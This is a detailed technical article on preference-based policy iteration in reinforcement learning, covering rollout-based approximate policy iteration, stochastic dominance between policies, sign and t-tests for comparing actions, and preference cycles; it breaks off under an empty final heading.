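# Preference-based policy iteration: learning to rank actions by comparing rollouts

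## Reinforcement learning with rollouts and classifiers

Preference-based policy iteration (PBPI) is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Most reinforcement learning programs learn from numerical rewards and look for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. PBPI instead learns from comparisons between actions. In a given situation, the program tries two actions in simulation and records which one led to the better outcome. It then uses many such records to train a model that ranks the available actions from best to worst. The training does not use the size of the difference between outcomes.

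Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park introduced the method in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), a paper for the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD in Athens. In August 2012 they published a longer version, *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, in the journal *Machine Learning*. Cheng and Hüllermeier worked at Marburg University at the time, and Fürnkranz and Park at the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to Paderborn University's biography of Hüllermeier, he returned there only in 2014, though readers often associate the work with Paderborn.

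Christian Wirth, a doctoral student of Fürnkranz in Darmstadt, then took up the method with him in two 2013 papers, *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* and *EPMC*, short for "every-visit preference Monte Carlo". In both, they try to learn from the intermediate steps of a run as well as its first step. In his thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Wirth recalls that few approaches of this kind existed when he began, and that he chose the 2012 algorithm as his starting point.

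All of these papers build on an algorithm that Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr of Duke University published in 2003. The algorithm already learns from simulated runs, but it scores them by their rewards.

### States, actions and rewards

A standard exercise in the field is to balance an upright pendulum on a cart. A controller keeps the pendulum from falling by pushing the cart left, pushing it right or leaving it alone. These three choices are the *actions*. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the pendulum's angle and how fast that angle is changing. Each action leads to a new state that depends partly on chance, because the pushes are noisy. Each action also brings a *reward*, which is a number. In Lagoudakis and Parr's *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, a short companion to their main 2003 paper, the reward is −1 when the pendulum drops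 past the horizontal, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step.

Such a problem is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. "Push the cart towards the side to which the pendulum leans" is a policy. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end. To score a trajectory one adds up its rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones:

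return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Lagoudakis and Parr set it to 0.95, so if the pendulum falls after 10 steps, the *discounted return* is −0.95^10, or about −0.60. If it falls after 50 steps, the return is about −0.08, and if it never falls, the return is 0. The longer the pendulum stays balanced, the higher the return, even though the only reward is a penalty for falling.

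Because of chance, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. What the learner tries to maximise is the expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of starting in state s and following the policy π. The *Q-function* gives the expected return of taking some action a in state s first, and following π only afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected V^π of the next state)

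If the pendulum leans to the right, the Q-value of a push to the left is the expected return when the controller makes that one push, even if it is a bad choice, and then goes back to its usual policy.

### Policy iteration

Q-values can be used to improve a policy. If the policy pushes left in some state, but pushing right once and then following the policy has a higher Q-value, the policy should push right there. *Policy iteration*, which dates to Ronald Howard's 1960 work, makes this change in every state at once, computes the new policy's Q-values, and repeats. No round makes the policy worse in any state, and if a round doesn't change the policy, it is optimal. In practice this takes surprisingly few rounds.

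Computing the values is difficult. Exact policy iteration needs the probability of every transition and a value for every state, and the pendulum has infinitely many states because its angle varies continuously. A common solution is to fit a function to the values of some states and use it to estimate the rest. Lagoudakis and Parr had two objections to this, and their own method uses no value function. First, the fitting methods typically minimise the squared error, whereas the theoretical guarantees depend on the largest error in any state, so a function can fit well overall and still lead the controller to choose bad actions in a few important states. Second, adding new features to the description of a state sometimes made performance surprisingly worse.

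### Simulated runs as training data

The method's main tool, the rollout, comes from backgammon, where players estimate the value of a position by playing it out to the end many times with different dice and averaging the points won or lost. Tesauro and Galperin's *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1997) describes this procedure with a fixed policy choosing the moves for both sides. Lagoudakis and Parr credit Tesauro and Galperin with being the first to use rollouts, which they did to improve a backgammon program while it played. In the reinforcement learning papers, a *rollout* is a simulated trajectory that starts with a chosen action in a chosen state and then follows the current policy.

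Rollouts need a *resettable simulator*, a model of the environment that can start from any chosen state. The papers call it a generative model. Given a state and an action, it returns a next state and a reward, and nobody has to know the underlying probabilities. This requirement is weaker than that of exact policy iteration, but it is still demanding. For example, a doctor cannot return a patient to last month's condition to see how the other drug would have worked.

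Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, gave the algorithm its main presentation. The later papers call it approximate policy iteration, or API, a name that also covers a wider family of methods. In the form in which Cheng and colleagues restate it, it goes like this:

1. Choose a set of sample states and an initial policy, normally a random one.
2. In each sample state, try every action. Reset the simulator to the state, take the action, and follow the current policy until the run ends or reaches a maximum length of L steps. Do this K times for each action.
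3. Average the K discounted returns of each action.
4. If one action has a significantly higher average than every other action, store the state together with that action as a training example. If no action stands out in this way, store nothing for this state.
5. Train a classifier on the stored examples.
6. Take the classifier as the new policy and go back to step 2, until the policy stops improving.

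The average in step 3 is an estimate of the Q-value:

Q̃(s, a) = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K) / K

where R_i is the discounted return of the i-th rollout. The cut-off at L steps costs little accuracy when γ is 0.95, because a reward 100 steps away then counts for only about 0.6% of its face value.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with e-mail. Here the inputs are states and the categories are actions. After training on a few hundred states, the classifier assigns an action to every other state. Lagoudakis and Parr mostly used support vector machines, which separate categories by as wide a margin as possible, and also tried neural networks.

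Suppose the pendulum leans to the right, and 100 rollouts per action give average returns of −0.60 for a push to the left, −0.35 for no push and −0.05 for a push to the right. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the individual returns, would probably confirm that the push to the right is best, and API would then add the state to the training set with that action as its label. If the pendulum is almost upright, the averages might be −0.03, −0.02 and −0.03. Chance alone can produce differences of that size, so API doesn't add this state to the training set.

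Lagoudakis and Parr's 2003 algorithm treated states without a clear winner less strictly than the restatement does. It trained the classifier on positive and negative examples, and a clearly bad action yielded a negative example even in such a state. Cheng and colleagues mention the difference in a footnote, but the version of API they tested PBPI against drops these states altogether, so it wastes somewhat more rollout data than the 2003 algorithm.

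Lagoudakis and Parr reported that, with about 200 sample states, their program learned to balance the pendulum in one or two rounds, starting from random behaviour. It also learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometre away, a task with five actions and states described by six numbers. That took about 5,000 sample states when they drew the states uniformly, but as few as 1,000 when they drew them from the places the next policy was likely to visit. The next policy does not exist yet at that stage, but one can imitate it in the simulator by running rollouts for all the actions in each state along a trajectory and taking the best action. Fewer samples are needed this way because classifiers work best on the kind of input they saw in training.

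Rollouts take a lot of computation. With 200 states, three actions and 100 rollouts per action, a single round requires 60,000 simulated runs. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, found that most of this computation went into states where the actions differed so little, if at all, that no reasonable number of rollouts could separate them. More went into states where the best action was clear long before the rollouts were finished. They instead allocated rollouts to states as needed and stopped sampling a state once the best action was clear. This reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten on the pendulum and on a second standard task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

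### What a single best action leaves out

API uses its estimated Q-values only to choose the best action, then discards them. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, explain why this can work well. A good policy is sometimes much simpler than its value function. For the pendulum, a rule about which way to push may fit in one sentence, while a value function has to capture how long the pendulum will stay up from every combination of angle and speed. Rough estimates are also often enough to find the best action, and a good classifier can compensate for a few wrong labels.

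Mistakes are common when the actions have similar Q-values, but they reduce the expected return only slightly. A wrong choice reduces it much more when the Q-values are far apart, though even crude estimates are then seldom wrong about which action is better.

The same argument shows a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which count every mistake equally. If such a classifier cannot get all the sample states right, it may misclassify one state in which the wrong push topples the pendulum in order to get two right in which the push hardly matters. Farahmand and colleagues therefore weight each mistake by the estimated gap in value between the actions, as other researchers had already done in related algorithms. A learner that receives only "better" and "worse" cannot do this, because it has no numbers from which to estimate the gap. Farahmand and colleagues also object to rollouts themselves,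 because each one gives an estimate for a single state and no information about its neighbours. The method therefore needs a lot of data, and it is hard to use when there is only a fixed set of recorded data and no simulator.

Cheng and colleagues had a different objection, that the classifier predicts one action per state and gives no information about the others. When a program explores, that is, tries something other than the action it currently rates best in case it turns out better, it therefore has no guidance on which alternatives are promising. Q-learning, the standard method that learns a number for every action in every state, does provide this information, but in their view it learns more than it needs, because choosing well does not require knowing exactly how much each action is worth. As a compromise, they proposed ranking the actions. The rollouts of step 2 already contain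 the necessary information, since API tries every action, but much of it is unused when only a clear winner counts.

### Arbitrary rewards

The more basic complaint was that somebody has to choose the sizes of the rewards relative to each other. In the pendulum task, where the only nonzero reward is −1 for a fall, replacing it with −2 or −1,000 multiplies every return by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged. But if each push also carries a small penalty for energy use, say −0.001, the ratio between the two numbers determines how much risk of a fall is worth taking to save a push.

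Cheng and colleagues give the example of a study of simulated cancer treatment whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Wirth points out that any finite penalty defines how many cured patients justify one death, while an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms.

Rewards often also have to guide the learner towards the goal, which makes them even harder to choose. Lagoudakis and Parr gave their bicycle a reward at every step, based on its progress towards the target. Wirth trained the same learning program to keep a bicycle upright with either a point for every step without a fall or a penalty for leaning. The choice greatly affected how fast the program learned, and the penalty for leaning seemed to suit the task better. But with that penalty, the program could learn to fall at once, because the penalty for a single step can be smaller than the total for a long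 ride with many small penalties.

People who know a task well can often compare two courses of action without being able to put a number on either. Chess commentators, for example, mark positions with symbols for "White is better" or "White has a decisive advantage". These symbols have a clear order, but nobody can translate them into a percentage of games won. Cheng and colleagues wanted a learner that could use such judgements directly. API cannot, because step 3 averages returns, and a judgement that one run was better than another does not provide a number to average.

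## Ordering trajectories, policies and actions without rewards

A good policy is usually defined as the one with the highest expected return, which requires rewards. A learner that receives only judgements such as "this run was better than that one" needs another definition. In the 2012 paper, Fürnkranz and colleagues propose one. They start from an ordering of trajectories, extend it to policies, and then rank the actions in each state.

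### Comparing trajectories

Write σ ⪰ σ′ if a user considers trajectory σ at least as good as trajectory σ′. The two usually begin in the same state, though they need not. Three further relations follow from this one:

- σ ≻ σ′, *strict preference*: σ ⪰ σ′ holds, but σ′ ⪰ σ does not.
- σ ∼ σ′, *indifference*: both hold.
- σ ⊥ σ′, *incomparability*: neither holds.

Suppose a courier robot can deliver a parcel late and damaged (A), on time but damaged (B), late but intact (C), or on time and intact (D). Its owner considers D the best outcome and A the worst, but will not say how to weigh lateness against damage. B and C are then incomparable, which is different from the owner being indifferent between them. A small refund for lateness would make an indifferent owner prefer C, but an owner who finds B and C incomparable might still be unable to rank them.

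Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate incomparability with agents that pursue several goals at once, as in their chemotherapy simulation, where one treatment may shrink the tumour more and another may be less toxic. They call ⪰ a partial order, but strictly a partial order has no ties between different trajectories. A relation that allows ties is a *preorder*, which is *total* if it leaves no pair incomparable.

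In ordinary reinforcement learning, any two trajectories can be compared by their returns, and any two policies by their expected returns. Without returns, comparing two policies means comparing two probability distributions over trajectories, some of which cannot be compared with each other.

### Comparing policies

*Stochastic dominance* compares distributions over totally ordered outcomes without averaging the outcomes. Distribution P dominates P′ if, for every outcome a, the probability of getting a or something better is at least as high under P as under P′.

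"Something better" needs more care when some outcomes are incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt a definition that William Massey published in 1987, which uses *increasing sets*. A set of trajectories is increasing if, whenever it contains a trajectory, it also contains every trajectory that is at least as good. For the robot, {B, D} is an increasing set, but {A, B} is not, because C and D are better than A and are missing from it. P dominates P′ if

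P(Γ) ≥ P′(Γ) for every increasing set Γ in a chosen family.

Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest a family with one set for each trajectory σ, containing σ and every trajectory at least as good. The family also includes the empty set and the set of all trajectories, whose probabilities are always 0 and 1.

Their numerical example has four trajectories. P gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and P′ gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. With the robot's ordering, the sums are:

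| Increasing set | Meaning for the robot | P | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least as good as A | any delivery | 1 | 1 |
| at least as good as B | on time | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| at least as good as C | intact | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| at least as good as D | on time and intact | 0.5 | 0.1 |

No sum is lower under P, so P dominates P′. P would still dominate P′ if the owner ranked B and C, in either order. The set for the worse of the two would then contain B, C and D, and its probability would be 0.9 under P and 0.6 under P′.

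A preference between policies should be transitive, so if one policy dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first should dominate the third. Fürnkranz and colleagues, citing Massey, make this depend on two conditions on a family of sets. The family must be *strongly separating*, meaning that whenever σ is not at least as good as σ′, some set in the family contains σ′ but not σ. It must also be a *determining class*, meaning that the probabilities of its sets determine the whole distribution.

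Transitivity needs neither condition. Mosler and Scarsini (1991) point out in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* that comparing probabilities over any family of sets gives a preorder, which is transitive by definition. If P(Γ) is at least P′(Γ), and P′(Γ) is at least P″(Γ), then P(Γ) is at least P″(Γ). Strong separation is useful because it makes dominance agree with the original ordering when each policy leads to a single certain trajectory. A determining class ensures that two different distributions cannot dominate each other.

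The choice of family matters more. *Aggregated bounding Markov processes applied to the analysis of tandem queues*, by Castel-Taleb, Mokdad and Pekergin, summarises Massey's theory, which contains a strong ordering that uses all increasing sets and weaker orderings that use fewer. The family in the 2012 paper gives a weaker ordering because it leaves out {B, C, D}, the set of deliveries in which at least one thing goes right.

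Suppose one policy produces A half the time and D half the time, while another produces B half the time and C half the time. Each policy is on time in half its runs and delivers the parcel intact in half. Only the first policy ever does both in the same run, so it dominates under the 2012 definition. But it also does neither in half its runs, while the second policy always does one or the other. If the family also includes {B, C, D}, neither policy dominates.

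Mosler and Scarsini describe the same difference in terms of numerical scores. With all increasing sets, P dominates P′ exactly when every scoring that respects the ordering gives P at least as high an average. With the smaller family, this has to hold only for some of these scorings, which for the robot are those where punctuality adds at least as much to the score of an intact parcel as to that of a damaged one. An owner who scores A, B, C and D at 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 violates this condition, and would get an average of 0.5 from the supposedly dominant policy and 0.9 from the other. The smaller family therefore requires an assumption about the sizes of differences, which the framework was supposed to avoid.

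### From policies to a ranking of actions

Under a partial order there may be no single best policy, so Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it. They call an action optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy chooses it there.

To rank the remaining actions, they set aside all the optimal policies and find the undominated ones among the rest. Actions that appear in this second group but not in the first rank second, and repeating the step gives the lower ranks. This ordering, in which actions can tie, is called a *Pareto ranking*.

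The layers also rank some actions that the original ordering leaves incomparable. Suppose the robot makes a single choice among three actions. The first always leads to B, the second leads to A or B with equal probability, and the third always leads to C. The first dominates the second, and nothing dominates the third, so the first and third share the top rank and the second ranks below them. The second and third are incomparable in the original ordering, since the second is sometimes on time and the third always delivers the parcel intact. The third ranks above the second only because the first dominates the second.

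Another difficulty is that every action counts as optimal in a state that an optimal policy never reaches, because changing the action there doesn't change any of the policy's trajectories. This includes disastrous actions. PBPI avoids this problem in practice because its rollouts start in the sample states.

The paper's ranking of states also ignores how likely each trajectory is. It puts a state in the top rank if any undominated trajectory starts there, even an extremely unlikely one.

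### How much remains undecided

Stochastic dominance is a demanding standard even when every pair of trajectories is comparable. For example, one policy might always drop the pendulum after 30 steps, while a second drops it after 10 steps in one run out of twenty and otherwise keeps it up forever. With the rewards and discount factor used earlier, their expected returns are about −0.21 and −0.03, so the second is clearly better. But it does not dominate the first, because it has only a 95% chance of lasting 30 steps and the first always does. Both policies can therefore be optimal by the 2012 paper's definition.

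Fürnkranz and colleagues present their framework as a generalisation of ordinary reinforcement learning. The idea of ordering policies does generalise it, but dominance doesn't reproduce the ordering by expected return when numerical rewards are available. Dominance agrees with expected return whenever it orders two policies, and it leaves many pairs unordered. Rather than computing dominance between policies, PBPI compares two actions by their average returns or by counting wins between rollouts, and these methods give an answer far more often.

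### When local choices add up to an optimal policy

PBPI learns which action is better in one state at a time, but its aim is a policy that is good overall. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open which conditions on the trajectory ordering guarantee that local preferences between actions are enough to find a globally optimal policy. They also lacked a counterpart to the Bellman equation, which in ordinary reinforcement learning computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They thought a preference-based version of Q-learning would need such a counterpart.

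Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, gave a partial answer. Their setting has finitely many steps, and a policy may use the whole history of a run. The preferences apply directly to distributions over trajectories. They must form a total preorder and satisfy a condition called *consistency*: if P ⪰ P′, then for any third distribution R and any α between 0 and 1,

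αP + (1 − α)R ⪰ αP′ + (1 − α)R.

In other words, improving what happens in one branch of the future, while the other branches stay the same, never makes the whole worse.

Under these assumptions an optimal policy exists, and a local test is enough to recognise one. A policy is optimal if, at every point a run can reach, changing the next action and then following the policy never gives a better distribution over trajectories. Rollouts make the same kind of comparison. The proof works backwards from the last step, using consistency to combine the best continuations after each possible event. For numerical rewards the result reduces to the Bellman equation.

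A total preorder alone does not guarantee that one policy is best at every moment. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a task with two actions, a⁰ and a¹, in which a fair coin determines what the agent observes after each action. If every possible trajectory begins with a⁰ and heads, the user wants a¹ used as often as possible, and otherwise as rarely as possible. At the start, tails is still possible, so the best plan never uses a¹. Once the agent has taken a⁰ and seen heads, using a¹ becomes better, so no policy is best at both moments.

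The theorem also covers goals that no reward function can express. For example, a doctor might compare treatments by chance of survival and consider side effects only to break exact ties. Any finite reward for milder side effects would sometimes outweigh a very small difference in survival, but the local test still works for this goal.

Stochastic dominance satisfies consistency, since mixing both distributions with the same third one preserves every inequality. But it is not total, and the local test can then fail. Suppose traffic sends the robot down the north road or the south road with equal probability, and it has two actions on each. On the north road, action 1 always leads to B, and action 2 leads to C or D with equal probability. On the south road, action 1 always leads to C, and action 2 leads to B or D with equal probability. On each road, neither action dominates the other. The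 four possible policies give these results:

| North | South | On time | Intact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action 1 | action 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| action 1 | action 2 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| action 2 | action 1 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| action 2 | action 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The last policy dominates the first, even if all increasing sets count. The three policies other than the first are undominated. Each action appears in at least one of them, so the actions on each road tie for the top rank. A robot that uses only these rankings could choose action 1 on both roads, which is the only policy that is not optimal. This cannot happen with a total, consistent preorder. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that any combination of optimal actions is then an optimal policy.

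### Preferences that go in circles

Counting wins avoids most incomparability but can violate transitivity. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (2016), Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues use a model from decision theory that allows for this. A function φ(f, f′) gives the strength of the preference for outcome f over outcome f′, with φ(f′, f) = −φ(f, f′). For two distributions p and q, the model takes the average over all pairs of outcomes:

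φ(p, q) = Σ p(f) · q(f′) · φ(f, f′)

A positive result means p is better. If φ is 1 for a better outcome, −1 for a worse one and 0 for a tie, the result is the probability that p wins minus the probability that q wins. No other information about the outcomes is necessary.

Their example uses three dice. Die X has a 4 on five faces and a 1 on the sixth. Die Y has a 3 on five faces and a 6 on the sixth. Die Z has a 2 on three faces and a 5 on the other three. X beats Y with probability 25/36, Y beats Z with probability 7/12, and Z beats X with probability 7/12. A program that kept switching to a die that beats its current one would never stop. No die stochastically dominates another, so by that standard all three are optimal.

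The solution here is to choose die X, Y or Z at random, with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. This mixture wins as often as it loses against any of the dice. Gilbert and others had shown in an earlier paper that such an optimal mixture of policies always exists, and the 2016 paper gives a way to learn one without a model of the environment. The program records how often each final outcome has occurred. At the end of a run, it uses φ to compute a reward by comparing the new outcome with that record. For a fixed record, this is an ordinary numerical reward, so the Bellman equation holds and Q-learning applies. The record changes more slowly than the Q-values, and Gilbert and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour comes as close to optimal as desired if the program explores little enough.

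"Preference-based policy iteration: learning to rank actions by comparing rollouts" also tests its method on a simulated car race, in which finishing is always better than elimination and a faster finish is better than a slower one. The method needs no penalty for elimination, but ordinary Q-learning does, so the comparison used three versions of Q-learning with different penalties. The method won 37% of its comparisons with the smallest-penalty version and lost about 36%. Against the other two versions, it won 48% and 54% and lost about 34% each time.

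This model can handle cycles, but it has no separate category for incomparable outcomes. Every pair needs a value of φ, which is 0 if neither outcome is better, so the robot's owner would have to enter B and C as a tie.

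## Deciding between two actions by rollouts

In each round, PBPI goes through its sample states and considers every pair of actions in each one. To find out which action of a pair is better, it calls a procedure that Fürnkranz and colleagues name EVALUATEPREFERENCE. The inputs are a state s, two actions a and b, and the current policy π. With rollouts, the procedure works like this:

1. Run K rollouts of action a and K rollouts of action b from state s, as in API.
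2. Compare the two sets of rollouts with a statistical test.
3. Return "a is better", "b is better" or "no preference".

PBPI stores the state and the ordered pair of actions as a training example only if there is a preference between the two actions. If there is none, other pairs in the same state can still produce examples.

This takes no more simulation than API, because each action's K rollouts can be reused in all of its comparisons. With five actions and 100 rollouts each, 500 simulated runs are enough to compare all ten pairs. The rest of the algorithm doesn't depend on how the procedure reaches its answer, so an expert's judgment that one chess move would have been better than another could replace the rollouts.

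### Comparing average returns

If the task has numerical rewards, "a is better than b" can simply mean that a has the higher Q-value. The procedure then averages the K returns of each action and applies a t-test. Fürnkranz and colleagues used an unpaired test that assumes equal variance for both actions:

t = (mean of a − mean of b) / (S · √(2/K))

Here S² is the average of the two sample variances. They tried values of K from 10 to 200 and significance levels of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. The significance level is the probability of finding a difference when none exists.

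Suppose the pendulum stays up for 60 steps on average after a push to the right and 45 steps after no push, with a standard deviation of 20 steps in both cases. Ten rollouts per action give t ≈ 1.68. A one-sided test requires at least 1.33 at level 0.1 and 1.73 at level 0.05, so the procedure finds a preference only at level 0.1. With 20 rollouts per action, the same averages and standard deviations give t ≈ 2.37, which is significant even at level 0.025.

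If PBPI tests each pair in both directions at level 0.05, it will produce a false preference between two equally good actions about 10% of the time. The largest version of the experiments had 17 actions, or 136 pairs, so a state where all actions were equally good would yield about 14 false examples. These do limited harm because they favour either action equally often and tend to cancel out over many states. API is less prone to such errors because its winner has to beat all 16 other actions. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis had also proposed a test for API that they considered more suitable for finding a clearly best action early.

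### Counting wins

Without numerical rewards, the procedure instead pairs the first rollout of a with the first rollout of b, the second with the second, and so on. Using the ordering of trajectories, it records each pair as a win for a, a win for b, a tie or an incomparable pair. It then applies a *sign test*, which ignores ties and incomparable pairs and treats each remaining pair as a coin toss. If n pairs remain and a wins w of them, the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well is

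p = [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w pairs out of n.

In their chemotherapy experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues simulated ten pairs of trajectories for each pair of actions and set the significance level at 0.1. In a one-sided test, an action needs eight wins out of ten, since eight wins give p = (45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or about 0.055, while seven give about 0.17. A two-sided test also counts results equally lopsided in the other direction, which doubles p, so an action needs nine wins (p ≈ 0.021). Fürnkranz and colleagues don't specify which test they used.

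Ties and incomparable pairs shrink the sample, and the required share of wins tends to rise:

| Pairs with a winner | Wins needed, one-sided | Wins needed, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | impossible |
| 3 or fewer | impossible | impossible |

If *a* wins four of the ten pairs and the other six are incomparable, the one-sided test finds a preference for *a*, just as it would if the six were ties. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, calls this a minor issue, but it matters more if the user was unwilling to weigh the outcomes against each other.

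Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the sign test as more conservative than the t-test. In the pendulum illustration, if the numbers of steps were normally distributed, the push to the right would win about 70% of pairs. With ten pairs and a threshold of eight wins, the sign test would detect the difference about 38% of the time, while a one-sided t-test at level 0.1 would detect it about 64% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a threshold of eight wins corresponds to a level of 0.055, not 0.1, and the rest because the sign test ignores how much longer the pendulum stayed up. In preliminary experiments, the researchers nevertheless found essentially the same qualitative results with either test.

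### When wins and averages disagree

The two versions can also favour different actions. Suppose action a returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while action b always returns 1. The averages are 4 and 1, so the t-test version favours a, given enough rollouts. But b wins 60% of the comparisons, so the other version favours b.

More rollouts make this disagreement clearer. With ten pairs, b reaches the sign test's threshold of eight wins only about 17% of the time, so the test usually shows no preference. With 100 pairs, the threshold is 57 wins, and b reaches it about three times in four. Meanwhile, the t-test gives stronger evidence that a is better.

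The function φ of Gilbert and colleagues can express either criterion. If φ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as in the dice example, action a scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 against b. If φ is instead the difference between the two returns, a scores 0.4 · 9 − 0.6 · 1 = 3, which is the difference between the actions' average returns.

The right criterion depends on the task. Someone who collects the return 100 times should choose a, which yields about 400 in total, compared with 100 for b. But if a rival has chosen a and the goal is to beat that rival once, b is the better choice. Weng similarly argues that winning more often is a natural aim in a competition, and that averages can be unsuitable when an agent faces a decision only a few times.

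But a learner that sees only comparisons can't choose between the criteria. If the large return were 1.1 instead of 10, the average of a would be 0.44 and b would be better by both criteria. Every comparison would still come out the same, so the learner couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Scores derived from the comparisons do not remove the conflict either. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training language models, gives an example using the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a score and the difference between two scores determines how often one option beats the other. The three options have scores of 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). The second therefore beats the first 90% of the time, and the third beats the first two thirds of the time but beats the second only 2 times in 11.

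Suppose action A leads to the first option with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3, while action B always leads to the third. A has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but B wins 50 comparisons out of 99 on average. Munos and colleagues obtain this mixture of the first two options by restricting the choice of policies, but in a rollout the environment's randomness can produce it.

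### Cycles among actions

Actions compared by wins can form a cycle, just as the three dice do. Munos and colleagues give an example with three policies, which can equally stand for three actions in one state. Each action has three equally likely outcomes, and a higher number is better:

| Action | Possible outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| b | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| c | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

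Action a has the better outcome in five of the nine possible pairings with b, so it beats b with probability 5/9. Likewise, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 5/9. The outcomes themselves are clearly ordered, so the cycle comes entirely from counting wins. Comparing averages would show no preference, apart from sampling error.

The sign test seldom detects such a cycle in a single state. With ten pairs, a reaches eight wins against b only about 11% of the time, and b reaches eight against a about 2.5% of the time. If many sample states resemble this one, the training set will contain about four examples with a above b for every one with b above a, and similar majorities for b over c and for c over a. PBPI turns these contradictory majorities into a ranking by voting among classifiers.

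The result also depends on whether the simulator uses the same random events for every action. In a second example, Munos and colleagues imagine three people scoring options a, b and c. The first person scores them 2, 1 and 3, the second 4, 6 and 5, and the third 9, 8 and 7. Each person has a consistent order, but two thirds of them prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The same numbers would apply to rollouts if all three actions shared the same random events, such as the noise in every push. The win probability would then rise from 5/9 to 2/3, although each action's possible outcomes and average would not change.

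Weng describes several ways to deal with cycles. One is to assume conditions that rule them out. Another is to use a voting rule, such as Copeland's, which ranks each option by how many others it beats. Here each action beats exactly one other, so Copeland's rule leaves all three tied. A third is to choose at random with suitable probabilities, as Gilbert and colleagues do with their dice.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that randomising also works in tasks that go on indefinitely. The preferences they study compare single steps, each consisting of a state and an action, and may form cycles even without randomness. For example, a user who prefers whichever of two rob
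 steps is better on two of three measures (position, speed and stability) can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats when the strength of the preference is averaged over all the steps of both.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if every fixed rule for choosing actions eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. The policy may have to choose at random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state. A computer can find it exactly in time that grows polynomially with the number of states times the number of actions. This is surprising because the number of fixed rules grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion. So good behaviour can be defined and computed despite cycles. But the solution is a set of probabilities, whereas PBPI learns a ranking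 of actions and takes the top one.

### Win counts and stochastic dominance

The win-counting version matches a definition from the 2011 paper. There, Cheng and colleagues call action a better than b in state s, under policy π, if

P(t(a) ≻ t(b)) > P(t(b) ≻ t(a))

where t(a) is the random trajectory that starts with a and then follows π. The 2012 paper added the framework of stochastic dominance, but its procedure still counts wins. Later overviews do not always separate the two. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the win criterion to the 2012 paper and objects that an optimal policy is then not well defined, because preferences can go in circles. The objection applies to the win-counting procedure, but dominance is transitive and cannot produce such cycles.

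Win counting settles many pairs of actions that dominance leaves open, but it can also contradict dominance. In the courier robot example, one action might deliver the parcel on time and intact 40% of the time, and late and damaged 60% of the time. Another might deliver it on time but damaged 40% of the time, late but intact 40% of the time, and late and damaged 20% of the time. Each action is on time in 40% of runs and delivers an intact parcel in 40%, but only the first ever does both in the same run. The first action therefore dominates by the 2012 definition. When its rollouts are compared with those of the second action, however, it wins 40% of the comparisons, loses 0.6 · 0.8 = 48% and ties the remaining 12%, so with enough rollouts the sign test would favour the dominated action.

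This reversal depends on the limited family of increasing sets in the 2012 paper. If all increasing sets count, one can pair the two actions' outcomes so that the dominant action's outcome is at least as good in every pair, which means it wins at least as often as it loses. The same holds whenever the outcomes are totally ordered.

The ranking PBPI learns is therefore not an estimate of the framework's Pareto ranking. It can put one action above another when both are optimal in the framework, and in cases like the robot's it can reverse the framework's order. Comparing average returns orders the examples consistently, apart from sampling errors, but requires numerical rewards.

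### What the procedure requires

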